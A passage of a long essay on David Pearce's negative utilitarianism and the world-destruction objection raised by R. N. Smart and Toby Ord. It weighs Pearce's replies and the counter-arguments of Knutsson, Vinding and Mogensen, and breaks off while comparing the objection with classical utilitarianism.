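# David Pearce and negative utilitarianism: the world-destruction objection and his replies

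## What negative utilitarianism is and which version Pearce holds

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that people can and should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature capable of it. He set out the plan in his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. According to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association promotes the use of technology to improve human biology. In ethics, Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian.

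Utilitarians judge an act by the happiness and suffering it leads to. Classical utilitarians hold that the right act produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians hold that it leaves the least suffering. Depending on the version of negative utilitarianism, happiness counts for nothing, can never outweigh suffering, or counts for less than suffering.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, policy A gives 99 of them 5 units of happiness each and the last one 40 units of suffering. Policy B gives everyone one unit of happiness and causes no suffering. A classical utilitarian scores A at 495 − 40 = 455 and B at 100, and so picks A. A negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight compares 40 units of suffering with none and picks B, and would still pick B if the 99 stood to gain 5 million units each.

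The idea goes back to Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that ethically there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness, or between pain and pleasure". He thought there is a direct moral call to help people who are suffering, but no similar call to make a man happier when he is doing well anyway. Popper had politics in mind, and *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on one of Pearce's websites, quotes his advice that public policy should fight avoidable misery and leave the increase of happiness mostly to private initiative, because the greatest happiness principle is too easy an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship.

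That page also wrongly credits Popper with the term "negative utilitarianism". R. N. Smart coined it in 1958, in a short reply arguing that the principle would require the destruction of the world. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reports Popper's answer that he had meant the principle as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and not as a criterion of right action. Ord adds that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever held the view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes his account and points to similar views, such as Joseph Mendola's proposal to judge acts and institutions by the worst outcomes they might lead to.

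Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism. In the absolute version, only suffering counts, so a joyful world and a barely pleasant one are equally good as long as nobody suffers in either. In the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. In the lexical threshold version, some amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, but happiness can outweigh smaller amounts. In the weak version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, though suffering counts for more than happiness.

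In the village, absolute and lexical negative utilitarians choose policy B however much happiness policy A produces. A threshold theorist first has to decide whether one person's 40 units of suffering exceed the threshold. For a weak negative utilitarian, the choice depends on how much more suffering counts than happiness. If it counts ten times as much, A scores 495 − 400 = 95 and loses to B's 100. If it counts nine times as much, A scores 495 − 360 = 135 and wins.

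### What Pearce argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative*

Pearce defends his ethic in "Why Be Negative?", section 2.7 of the book, in the chapter *Why?* on his site HedWeb. He doesn't question the value of making happy people happier, but he attaches value "in a distinctively moral sense" only to actions that reduce suffering, and he gives pleasure no inherent moral value. He concludes that, from a purely ethical point of view, it would not matter if nothing had ever existed. He also concludes that if ending the world were the only way to end the suffering in it, people with the means would be obliged to do it. He grants that this looks bizarre and perverse, and says that it comes from compassion, not from a death wish.

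Pearce's main reason is that a universe without feeling has nothing wrong with it, whereas suffering is bad in a way that the sufferer recognises directly. He writes that no happiness "can notionally justify the indescribable horrors of Auschwitz", and extends the claim to the pain and despair that occur every second of every day. He says readers may resist such claims because most people read them while feeling fairly well, and memory depends on mood, so even someone who was once in great pain can't properly recall what it was like.

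The Auschwitz sentence establishes less than Pearce needs. *Why Not To Be Negative*, an online reply to the passage, distinguishes the claim that *some* amount of suffering is beyond any compensation from the claim that *every* amount is. Auschwitz is evidence for the first claim at most. The reply's author rejects the second because it would be a very great wrong, in his or her view, to lose all of life's joy in order to avoid a stubbed toe. Even the first claim may rest on a failure of imagination, since the happiness needed to outweigh Auschwitz might exist but be more than anyone can picture.

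This last point is a bigger problem for Pearce than for most people, because he predicts happiness more intense than anyone alive can imagine. If comfortable people misjudge agony because they are not in it, they should be just as wrong about a joy that no one has yet felt.

Pearce often illustrates his position with Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). The people of Omelas are wonderfully happy, but all their happiness depends on the torment of a single child. They know about the child, and most come to accept the arrangement, but a few leave. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a question-and-answer thread on the Philosophy Forum, Pearce says he would walk away because no amount of pleasure morally outweighs the abuse of even one child. He says he would also politely decline a genie's offer of millions of years of indescribable happiness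 in exchange for harming one child. The exchange took place no earlier than 31 May 2020, the date of an article Pearce links to in the thread.

Many non-utilitarians would also refuse the bargain, because the city uses the child. Pearce objects to weighing the citizens' happiness against the child's suffering. In another online discussion, a questioner pointed out that walking away from Omelas does nothing for the child. Pearce replied by imagining an offer to create a second, identical Omelas. He would decline it and would also painlessly "retire" the original, so his position goes well beyond refusing to take part.

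### The abolitionist project

Pearce campaigns for what he calls the abolitionist project, the use of biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. BLTC Research's current abstract of *The Hedonistic Imperative* gives the goal as a world in which no experience falls below "hedonic zero", the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant. On the Philosophy Forum, Pearce offered a rough scale in which human experience now runs from −10 to +10, with most people's usual mood near zero, and a future civilisation might live between +70 and +100.

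In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of two talks published on HedWeb, Pearce argues for changing biology and not just society. Twin studies suggest that each person has a partly heritable set point of well-being and tends to drift back to it, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce cites research finding that people who had lost the use of their limbs were typically neither more nor less unhappy six months after the accident than before it. If that is how mood works, prosperity and good government will not end suffering on their own.

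Pearce considers three technical ways to end suffering. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres would give constant bliss, but creatures in that state would have no interest in raising young and couldn't tell good news from bad. Better drugs might work, though it would be odd to medicate every child from birth. He prefers genetic engineering, with parents choosing genes that raise their children's hedonic set points.

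People would still need something to guide their behaviour, as pain does now. Pearce proposes "gradients of well-being", in which the difference between better and worse feelings guides behaviour, wherever both fall on the scale. Someone touching a hot stove could feel much less wonderful than before, and would pull their hand away. Existing tastes could also survive, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still do so while enjoying both far more. The plan covers animals too, and includes an end to animal farming and to predation in the wild. This is very far from the approach of Popper, who distrusted utopian schemes and wanted piecemeal reform, and *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* acknowledges the irony.

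Pearce argues for the project separately from negative utilitarianism, which he describes as one denomination of "a broad church". In the *Why?* chapter he first appeals to prudence, arguing that people spend much of their lives trying to be happy and often fail, so it is rational for them to adopt the method that works. In the 2007 talks he turns to ethical traditions. For classical utilitarians the project is "Bentham plus biotechnology", and Buddhists already put suffering at the centre of their concern. People who also value art, friendship and justice will still drop everything when they or their loved ones are in agony. Pearce argues that no person or moment has special status in physics, so anybody's agony deserves the same urgency.

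Pearce answers the complaint in HedWeb's *Objections*. He observes that non-utilitarians usually value pain for what it does, as a warning or a spur, rather than for how it feels. If gradients of well-being can serve the same functions, then ending suffering removes nothing that non-utilitarians care about. People can therefore support the project without becoming utilitarians, since support requires only "an absence of malice".

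This is a good argument if the replacement works. Pearce concedes that it may not, because some kinds of judgement or self-examination might require real unpleasantness, and the project would then appeal to fewer people. He is also inconsistent about religion. In the talks he suggests to Jews, Christians and Muslims that a merciful God could hardly want less than the well-being of all sentient creatures, while in *Objections* he describes every major religion except perhaps Buddhism as incompatible with abolition. People who agree on the project may still disagree about what to do if it fails or if somebody finds a quicker way of ending suffering, and in those cases it matters a great deal which version of negative utilitarianism they hold.

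### Which version he holds

Ord takes Pearce, "as far as I understand", to support a version of the lexical threshold view, and quotes the Auschwitz passage as evidence. On its own, the passage fits that view, since both of Pearce's examples involve terrible suffering on a vast scale. But in the same section of the book, Pearce denies that pleasure has any inherent moral value. A threshold theorist can't hold this, because happiness must have some moral value below the threshold.

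Pearce had also criticized the idea of a threshold below which pain doesn't count as suffering. In *The Pinprick Argument*, which he wrote in 2005 for BLTC Research, the name he uses for his websites, he asks whether it would really be better for life never to have arisen if a pinprick were the only unpleasant experience in its history. A negative utilitarian could reply that a pinprick is mere pain, not suffering. Pearce calls this reply ad hoc. He asks where the cut-off is, who decides, and whether the fate of the world should rest on an arbitrary point on a scale. He finds theories that merely give suffering extra weight more plausible, but he no longer counts them as pure negative utilitarianism.

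The remaining position is that even a pinprick is too much suffering, which Pearce does not quite assert. He admits that being willing to sacrifice the world over a pinprick violates our deepest moral intuitions, but adds that natural selection shaped those intuitions and that they may be no better a guide to ethics than they have been to physics.

Second-hand reports conflict on which version Pearce holds. In the comments on lukeprog's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), one reader reported that Pearce had agreed he was a threshold negative utilitarian. Another doubted it, having seen discussions in which Pearce would not let huge quantities of pleasure outweigh small pains.

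Pearce later wrote, in the Philosophy Forum thread (after May 2020), that his position could be called indirect negative utilitarianism but "is really just strict negative utilitarianism". He was explaining why he wants the law to treat life as sacred, so "strict" here mostly means that following such rules is consistent with the theory when they reduce suffering. In 2005, however, he had used "strict NU" for the position that most people think fails because of the pinprick objection.

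Pearce states his position most clearly in the discussion in which he refused a second Omelas. His comments there are undated, but he uses the word "longtermism", which philosophers coined around 2017, so they can't be much older than that. Asked how small a chance of suffering a negative utilitarian would accept before preferring that everyone die, Pearce said he had never considered the question. He said that if he could be completely certain that negative utilitarianism was correct, the slightest risk of even trivial suffering would be too high, but that prudence called for humility and he would need to think some more. A threshold theorist would not give that answer, because the purpose of a threshold is to excuse trivial suffering. Pearce's hedge concerns how sure he is of the theory, so it doesn't soften what the theory requires.

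That leaves the absolute and the lexical versions, which require different things once suffering is gone. A lexical negative utilitarian would then have to produce as much happiness as possible, because no suffering would remain to take priority, while an absolute one would have no moral work left to do. Pearce agrees with the absolute version here. In 1995 he wrote that morality becomes redundant if suffering becomes biologically impossible, and in 2005 that a negative utilitarian who saw the abolitionist project succeed would have met every moral responsibility. He does not count any value he sees in further happiness as moral value.

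Pearce's texts therefore fit the absolute version best, though he holds it with less than full confidence. Ord attributes to him a view that is easier to defend than his own. Pearce cannot answer the world-destruction objection by saying that only suffering on the scale of Auschwitz would call for destroying the world.

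## The objection: Smart's world-exploder and Ord's essay

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) fills two pages of the philosophy journal *Mind*. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
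3. If the ruler doesn't, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
4. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so negative utilitarianism makes it the ruler's duty.
5. Using the weapon would be wicked.
6. Negative utilitarianism is therefore mistaken.

The second premise is a stipulation, and hardly anyone would deny the third. The fourth has a gap, because a weapon that killed only humans would leave the animals, whose suffering might rise or fall without people. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) allows for a version in which the weapon kills every sentient being on Earth. If there is no sentient life elsewhere, no suffering would remain, so no other act could leave less.

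Smart thinks a utilitarian who counts happiness can explain why destroying the world is wicked, since many of the victims would have enjoyed their lives. He wonders in a footnote whether conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but finds the metaphysics of that feeling odd.

He then turns to ordinary murder. For a negative utilitarian, a painless killing benefits the victim. Relatives may grieve or lose a breadwinner, and a society with no rule against murder might become chaotic. Smart answers that mourners ought to be glad for the victim, and that the state could prevent chaos by licensing killings. Even a painful killing could benefit the victim, because the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually outweigh the brief misery of "the stiletto in his back".

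Suppose a man has 40 years left and suffers 10 units a year, or 400 in all. Stabbing him to death causes him 50 units of suffering and his family 150 units of grief, so the murder replaces 400 units with 200. If the murderer stabs the whole family, nobody grieves, and each death replaces 400 units with 50. The side effects that normally count against murder shrink as the killing spreads, and disappear when no one is left.

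Popper's other two principles, on tolerance and tyranny, seem to forbid killing everybody. Smart replies that these principles have a straightforward justification that doesn't apply here. For example, even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but there is no long run after the world ends. He adds that if the principles do stand alone, they conflict with minimising suffering in this case, and anyone who takes that aim seriously should override them. This last claim begs the question against Popper, who could give tolerance priority, but it works against Pearce, whose ethics has no second foundational principle.

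### Who the objection was for

Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who published it before Smart, in 1955, as a problem for his own view. Hedenius was not a utilitarian, because he also valued things other than well-being (Knutsson 2016), but he thought there are evils that no good can counterbalance. The oldest known version of the objection therefore concerns something close to the lexical threshold view, while Smart's concerns the view that only suffering matters.

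Popper denied that he had proposed a criterion of right action, though Ord says Popper supposed that such a criterion would lead to Smart's conclusion. Magnus Vinding, who wrote the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique of Ord, thinks Ord makes Popper's claims sound too modest. Popper called his three principles the most important ones of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics", and he called the fight against suffering a duty without limiting it to governments. But Vinding agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian, so the world-exploder objection doesn't apply to him on either reading.

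Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, restated the argument in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). He thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he didn't claim to have refuted anyone. He doubted that many people would accept negative utilitarianism once they saw where it led, but allowed that somebody might be attracted enough to accept it anyway, as Pearce does. J. J. C. Smart also saw merit in putting the removal of misery first as a rule of thumb, because people agree more readily that toothache is bad than that poetry is good. In a 1989 paper, *Negative utilitarianism*, he wrote that charitable readers should not treat Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

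### Ord's case against each version

Ord addressed his 2013 essay to friends in the effective altruism movement who called themselves negative utilitarians. He is sympathetic to utilitarianism, so he attacks only the unequal treatment of happiness and suffering. He repeats Smart's objection and adds that the destruction could be violent, but most of his arguments don't involve killing, and they apply to different versions of the theory.

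| Argument | Absolute | Lexical | Lexical threshold | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pinprick | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Continuity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Incoherence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Worse for everyone | Yes | Yes | Above the threshold | Yes |
| Murder and healthcare | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often |

Ord is wrong to write that Popper's reply was pretty much the end of the academic debate. Knutsson cites J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself in a 1963 symposium as "sort of" a negative utilitarian, and Thomas Metzinger, who proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" in 2003. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist placed themselves in the negative utilitarian family in 1995, though they endorsed the world-destruction objection to the strict version. The German paper *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* finds no satisfactory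 version based on pleasure and pain, but two based on preferences that deserve more study. Much of the support, however, went to milder views than Pearce's.

The indifference argument starts with a utopia that contains no suffering. Its people are about to lose almost all their joy. Their only remaining pleasures will be muzak and potatoes, but still nobody will suffer. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent the loss would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

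A lexical negative utilitarian would save the utopia, since happiness breaks ties. Against that version, Ord imagines someone in the utopia pricking their thumb on a rose thorn, a pain that the scent of the rose outweighs for them. If the only way to avoid the prick were to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, both lexical and absolute negative utilitarians would be obliged to do it. Ord calls both theories "devastatingly callous", because everyone would end up far worse off, including the person spared the prick.

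Vinding objects that "threat", "loss" and "destroy" suggest pain, although by stipulation nobody in the poorer world minds. He asks the reader to imagine that neither world exists yet and to choose between one of great bliss and one of perfectly untroubled people. He doubts that choosing the untroubled world would be wrong. In the thorn example, he questions whether pleasure at one moment can make up for suffering at another. The reframing is a fair test and softens the intuition, but it doesn't change Ord's original case. The people in that case already exist and could keep their joy without harming anyone, and the absolute theory still gives no reason to let them.

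### The continuity argument

A threshold theorist can dismiss the thorn example. Ord argues against the threshold version by lining up levels of suffering from a pinprick to extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step makes suffering infinitely worse, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick.

Suppose there are 100 steps from a pinprick to agony, and each makes the suffering at most ten times worse. One person's agony is then at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, and the agony of a million people at most 10¹⁰⁶ times as bad. A threshold theorist admits that some happiness can outweigh a pinprick. If one happy year is enough, and happy years add up, then 10¹⁰⁶ of them outweigh a million people in agony, which the threshold view rules out. To avoid this conclusion, its defender has to say that some barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely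 worse, or that one extra pinprick can do so, or that at some point more happiness stops adding value.

Knutsson denies that the defender needs infinities or a sharp line. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, and the boundary between bearable and unoutweighable suffering could be just as vague. He also suggests a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world can be worth at most a million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never two million. Vinding adds that Ord assumes that real numbers can represent value and that value adds up in the ordinary way, which defenders of lexical views reject.

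The vagueness reply is reasonable, but it leaves the defender unable to say which agonies are beyond compensation. The ceiling on the value of happiness amounts to the last of Ord's three options. It is hard to accept because, in a world already near the ceiling, another billion joyful lives would be worth almost nothing.

Ord's argument also settles less than it seems to, because its practical implications depend on the size of the steps. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. If each lived 100 happy years, the total would be 10³⁰ happy years. But if agony is as bad as the tenfold steps allow, it would take 10¹⁰⁶ happy years to outweigh a million people in agony, so even a theorist who rejected the threshold would give their suffering more weight than all that future happiness. If each step made suffering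 only 10 per cent worse, agony would be about 13,800 times as bad as a pinprick. Fewer than 14 billion happy years would then outweigh the million people's agony, and eight billion happy people would live that many in under two years.

### Mogensen's route to a threshold view

Mogensen shows that a threshold view follows from claims that many people who have never heard of negative utilitarianism would accept. In his version, which is about whole lives, some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it.

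His argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that for any number of good lives, there is some number of lives not worth living such that adding both groups together would make things worse. He also assumes that of any two populations one is at least as good as the other, that betterness is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

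If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 barely bad ones, then two would be no worse than 2,000, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. The premise about ten billion tortured lives rules this out, and the same reasoning applies to any number in place of 1,000. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

By the other premise, enough barely bad lives, perhaps a trillion, can outweigh a utopia of any size, so that adding both is worse than adding nothing. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so adding the utopia and one tortured life is also worse than adding nothing.

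Ord's chain gives some reason to doubt the premise about the ten billion. But a similar chain running from tortured lives down to barely bad ones would imply that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it very hard to believe. Someone who rejects the threshold because of Ord's chain should be ready to accept this conclusion too.

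Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold view, and thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. He finds this problem less severe than it is for the view that only suffering counts. The threshold might be so low that nobody will ever live a life below it, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself imply a duty to do anything. Pearce can't use either reply to defend the absolute version. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable doesn't help much either, because some number of tortured lives would still outweigh any utopia, and even ten billion is small compared with 10²⁸. The remaining option is to hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones.

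Mogensen also doubts that Omelas supports a threshold. He imagines that the tormented child lives in a far-off country and that the city's joy doesn't depend on the torment, though rescuing the child would destroy that joy. In this case he no longer feels that the citizens must give up their happiness, which suggests that the original story prompts that feeling because the city uses the child.

### When everyone would be worse off

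A weak negative utilitarian could accept all of this and still give suffering extra weight. Ord calls that incoherent. Saying that a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness requires a common scale, and he can think of only two. One is how much each matters morally, which makes the claim false by definition. The other is how much each affects a person's well-being. Vinding proposes felt intensity as a third. It may be impossible to measure, but classical utilitarians also need to compare happiness with suffering.

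If the scale is well-being, Ord directs what he considers his main argument at every version of negative utilitarianism. If each person wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, everybody gains 5 units overall. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering ten times the weight scores the trade at 10 − 50 = −40 per person and must prevent it. With a weight of 1.5, the score is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the trade is allowed, but trading 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness would score −1.5. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians forbid all such trades. A threshold theorist has to forbid the original trade only if 5 units of suffering exceed the threshold, but would then forbid it even for a million units of happiness.

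Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to the theatre, are weaker than his arithmetic. Knutsson points out that a healthy person on a treadmill may not be suffering, and that exercise prevents later suffering. In his clearer example, someone lets a medical company make them ill for money, then spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson thinks it reasonable to call that imprudent.

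His reply to the arithmetic is that suffering may outweigh equally intense happiness for the person who feels both, as well as morally. If suffering is ten times worse than happiness is good, trading 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness leaves each person 40 units worse off, so their interests no longer conflict with the moral verdict. This rescues the weak version, but it implies that people who gladly make such trades, and don't regret them, have misjudged their own good.

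Knutsson also reports a case from Torbjörn Tännsjö in which a patient who survives will have 100 more units of happiness than suffering. Once suffering gets its extra moral weight, however, the total is −1. A doctor following that total would let her die, although her life would be well worth living to her.

### Murder and healthcare

Ord ends with consequences much like Smart's. If only suffering counts, then, side effects aside, the death of one's mother is about as good as her living on in constant bliss, free of suffering. He doubts that her family's grief could change this, since they will grieve whenever she dies. Even if their grief always did change it, a negative utilitarian would still have to think that murder is great for the victim.

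Knutsson answers that the death would only be less bad than the alternative, as when someone puts down a moose that a car has hit. He and Vinding note that a negative utilitarian who counts frustrated preferences can regard death as a harm. Vinding adds that a murder victim's horror may outweigh the suffering that the rest of their life would have held, especially if the most extreme suffering takes priority over anything milder. These are good points about actual murders, but they don't help Pearce with a painless one, because he counts only suffering and the victim feels none.

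Ord also claims that negative utilitarians should want healthcare that saves as few lives as possible, and should copy North Korea's system rather than France's or Germany's. This is the weakest argument in the essay, because a failing health system leaves people to die slowly and in pain. Vinding suggests Belgium and the Netherlands as better models, since pain relief is widely available there and voluntary euthanasia is legal. Their hospitals also save lives, and here a strict negative utilitarian has to disagree with most doctors, because on that view a patient's happy years ahead are no reason to save her unless her survival spares somebody suffering.

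## Pearce's replies and how far each one goes

Pearce accepts the central step of Smart's argument. In *The Pinprick Argument*, his 2005 essay for BLTC Research, he writes that a negative utilitarian is "logically compelled" to accept the destruction of the world if it could be done painlessly. In the Omelas discussion, he also said he would painlessly retire the city. Pearce (2025), in *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, called a future in which either technology or human extinction ends suffering "win-win" from a negative utilitarian perspective.

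Most of Pearce's replies are therefore practical reasons why a negative utilitarian in the actual world should not try to end it. They no longer apply if a painless method exists. Only his argument that moral intuitions are unreliable bears on whether the theory is true. He also counters that classical utilitarianism threatens civilisation more than his own view does.

### Distress and disappointment

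In the 2005 essay, Pearce first replies that planning and carrying out the extinction of all sentient life would inevitably cause distress, since even thinking about it is upsetting. He concludes that negative utilitarians don't have to argue for extinction, though they can still think the world should never have existed.

This doesn't follow. Dentists cause pain to prevent more of it, and anyone who wants to minimise suffering has to approve of them. Distress would rule out destroying the world only if it exceeded all the suffering that the destruction prevented, which Pearce doesn't try to show. In Smart's example the ruler already has the weapon, so hardly any planning is needed.

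Pearce later gave a more general version in a Philosophy Forum exchange with the users Pfhorrest and Olivier5. He pointed out that negative utilitarians want to abolish all experience below hedonic zero, including disappointment. If a proposal causes "even the slightest hint of disappointment", for example because people would miss out on a glorious future, it isn't a negative utilitarian proposal, other things being equal.

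He applies much the same test to cats. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, he says that he personally wouldn't be sad if the cat family peacefully died out, but he proposes editing cats' genes to make them less violent because extinction would outrage cat lovers. The two policies are otherwise roughly equal, since either would spare the cats' prey, so the feelings of cat lovers can decide between them.

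Other things are far from equal when the world ends, because its end would also prevent future suffering. Suppose eight billion people learn that the end is coming, and the news causes each of them 5 units of suffering before they die, or 40 billion units in all. If each would otherwise suffer 10 units a year, they would suffer just as much in six months of ordinary life. Over three centuries, a population of that size would suffer 24 trillion units, 600 times the suffering caused by the news.

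If everyone died instantly and without warning, nobody would feel disappointed, and no one would survive to mourn.

A deeper problem with the test is that Pearce counts only people's sadness at missing a wonderful future, when they are usually sad because that future would have been good. A pill that removed the sadness would also remove his objection. As Ord writes, most people want humanity to continue because they see some positive value in it, and someone who is only trying to minimise suffering can't give that reason.

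### Failed attempts, childlessness and the law

In 2005 Pearce guessed that at most a few thousand people called themselves negative utilitarians. He didn't expect them ever to be well organised or to persuade many others, and he thought no foreseeable catastrophe would kill everyone. A campaign to end the world would therefore fail, and plotting it would only make people suffer. If so, negative utilitarians ought to oppose any such campaign on their own principles. This is the core of indirect negative utilitarianism, which holds that suffering is the only measure of outcomes but that people reduce it best by following ordinary moral rules.

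Knutsson (2019) collects further reasons to doubt that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room and nobody would be left to help them. If every sentient creature on Earth died, sentient life could evolve again. If humanity survived, people might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, a point he credits to Pearce, but they might also spread suffering into space. Knutsson doesn't claim to know which of these considerations outweigh the others.

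All this gives a negative utilitarian good reason not to try to destroy the world, but the reason depends on facts that could change. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) describes suffering in intelligent beings as a deep source of existential risk, because people who were happy by nature would never think of ending the world. If that risk is real, somebody might succeed, so Pearce no longer sounds certain that an attempt would fail.

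Pearce makes a related argument about antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He calls himself a "soft" antinatalist, who wouldn't choose to have children but doesn't campaign for others to stay childless. He thinks a campaign would defeat itself because the next generation would consist of the children of people who ignored it. Suppose half of a population leans towards antinatalism and has one child per couple, the other half has three, and children share their parents' leanings. The antinatalist share falls to 25 per cent after one generation and 10 per cent after two.

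Pearce considers this selection effect fatal to "hard" antinatalism as a way of ending suffering. He is probably right, although people also pick up antinatalist views from books and friends, which would slow their decline. But selection requires survivors, so it can work against a movement that only some people join but not against a weapon that kills everybody at once.

Pearce wants the law to treat life as sacred, but he calls the sanctity of life a "fiction", so this position also rests on consequences. His example in the exchange with Pfhorrest and colleagues is that the law should forbid pain specialists to kill their patients without consent. A strict negative utilitarian might think that painlessly killing someone with incurable pain benefits them. The reason for the rule is presumably that patients who were afraid of their doctors would avoid them and suffer more.

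Knutsson is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, but he doesn't think that useful rules answer the world-destruction objection. Such rules affect how people make decisions, while under the theory an act's results still determine whether it is right, so killing everyone could be right even for a person whose good habits would prevent it. It might also be best for nearly everybody to refuse even to consider mass killing, but for one president or dictator to be prepared for it in special circumstances. And a utilitarian who ever allows direct calculation will surely allow it when the whole world is at stake. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises the theory to count frustrated needs rather than pain.

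The indirect approach also makes it hard to tell what negative utilitarians believe. In 2005 Pearce suggested that they might do best not to spread their ethic under its own name, and to openly give weight to other people's positive values. He has been far more candid himself. But Pearce (2026) explains that talk of "ending suffering" worries people who fear extinction, and that describing a future of bliss makes it explicit that he means paradise "rather than oblivion". He may well mean it, but a negative utilitarian who thought paradise and oblivion equally good would have the same reason to talk about paradise.

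### Ending suffering without killing

If biotechnology can end suffering while everyone lives, nobody has to choose between suffering and extinction. In BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?*, Pearce defends this plan by comparing it to curing chronic pain syndrome. The easiest way to abolish the syndrome might be to kill the patients, but nobody treats that as a reason to stop looking for a cure. Researchers work within limits, such as not killing people and not performing unethical experiments, and Pearce would put the same limits on abolishing suffering.

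The analogy defends the abolitionist project well, but it doesn't defend negative utilitarianism. People who think doctors may not kill their patients usually believe that patients have a right to live, or good years ahead of them. A strict negative utilitarian values these only as means to reducing suffering, so Pearce can adopt the limits only as useful rules. He seems to recognise this, since he concludes that an abolitionist needn't be any kind of utilitarian.

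The plan is also slow. In 2005 Pearce expected neuroscientists to find the brain's final common pathway of pleasure within a few years. About fifteen years later, he wrote on the Philosophy Forum that the molecular signature of pure bliss was still unknown, although researchers had narrowed its location to a cubic centimetre of the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain. Pearce also quotes a *Nature* news report of June 2026 that describes the first precise editing of human embryos' genomes, with a technique far from ready for clinics. He now hopes artificial intelligence could cut the work from centuries to decades, but he fears political obstacles make this utopian.

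A strict negative utilitarian who could choose between a century of genetic reform and an instant, painless end to the world would have to choose the end, because billions of creatures would suffer during the reform. Pearce finds it "dispiriting" that they will. He told an antinatalist on the forum that he backs biotechnology anyway because he couldn't think of a "sociologically credible alternative". That is a judgement about what people will accept, so it gives no reason to spare the world if their acceptance doesn't matter.

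### Distrusting intuition

Smart's argument depends on the premise that destroying the world would be wicked, which most people accept because it seems obvious. Pearce replies, as he does about the pinprick, that natural selection shaped our moral intuitions. One would expect natural selection to produce a horror of extinction. On the Philosophy Forum he asks whether intuitions of absurdity should weigh more in ethics than in quantum physics.

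This reply would still apply if Smart's weapon existed, but it also gives reason to doubt Pearce's own evidence. He relies on readers' reactions to Omelas and Auschwitz, and if evolution has distorted our feelings about killing, it may have distorted those reactions too.

Pearce has a way to exempt suffering, since he holds that sufferers recognise its badness directly and that nobody's agony is special. This is reasonable, but it is far from enough to establish his theory. The experience of agony doesn't show that only suffering counts, or that painlessly killing a contented stranger does them no harm. A joyful person could also claim to feel directly that joy is good.

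Physicists, moreover, gave up common sense because experiments contradicted it, but no experiment has contradicted the belief that mass killing is wrong. That belief conflicts with a moral theory whose support comes partly from other intuitions. A reader therefore has to decide which intuitions to trust, and distrusting all of them would leave Pearce with very little support for his theory.

### The comparison with classical utilitarianism

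Pearce began his counter-attack in the 2005 essay by turning the pinprick case against classical utilitarianism. Suppose the world contains exactly a million units of pleasure and a million units of pain. A classical utilitarian would be indifferent between saving the world and ending it, and one more pinprick would bring the total to −1 and create a duty to end it. This example is less damaging than the original because a world with a million units of pain is already badly off, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would end a world with a million units of pleasure and a single pinprick.

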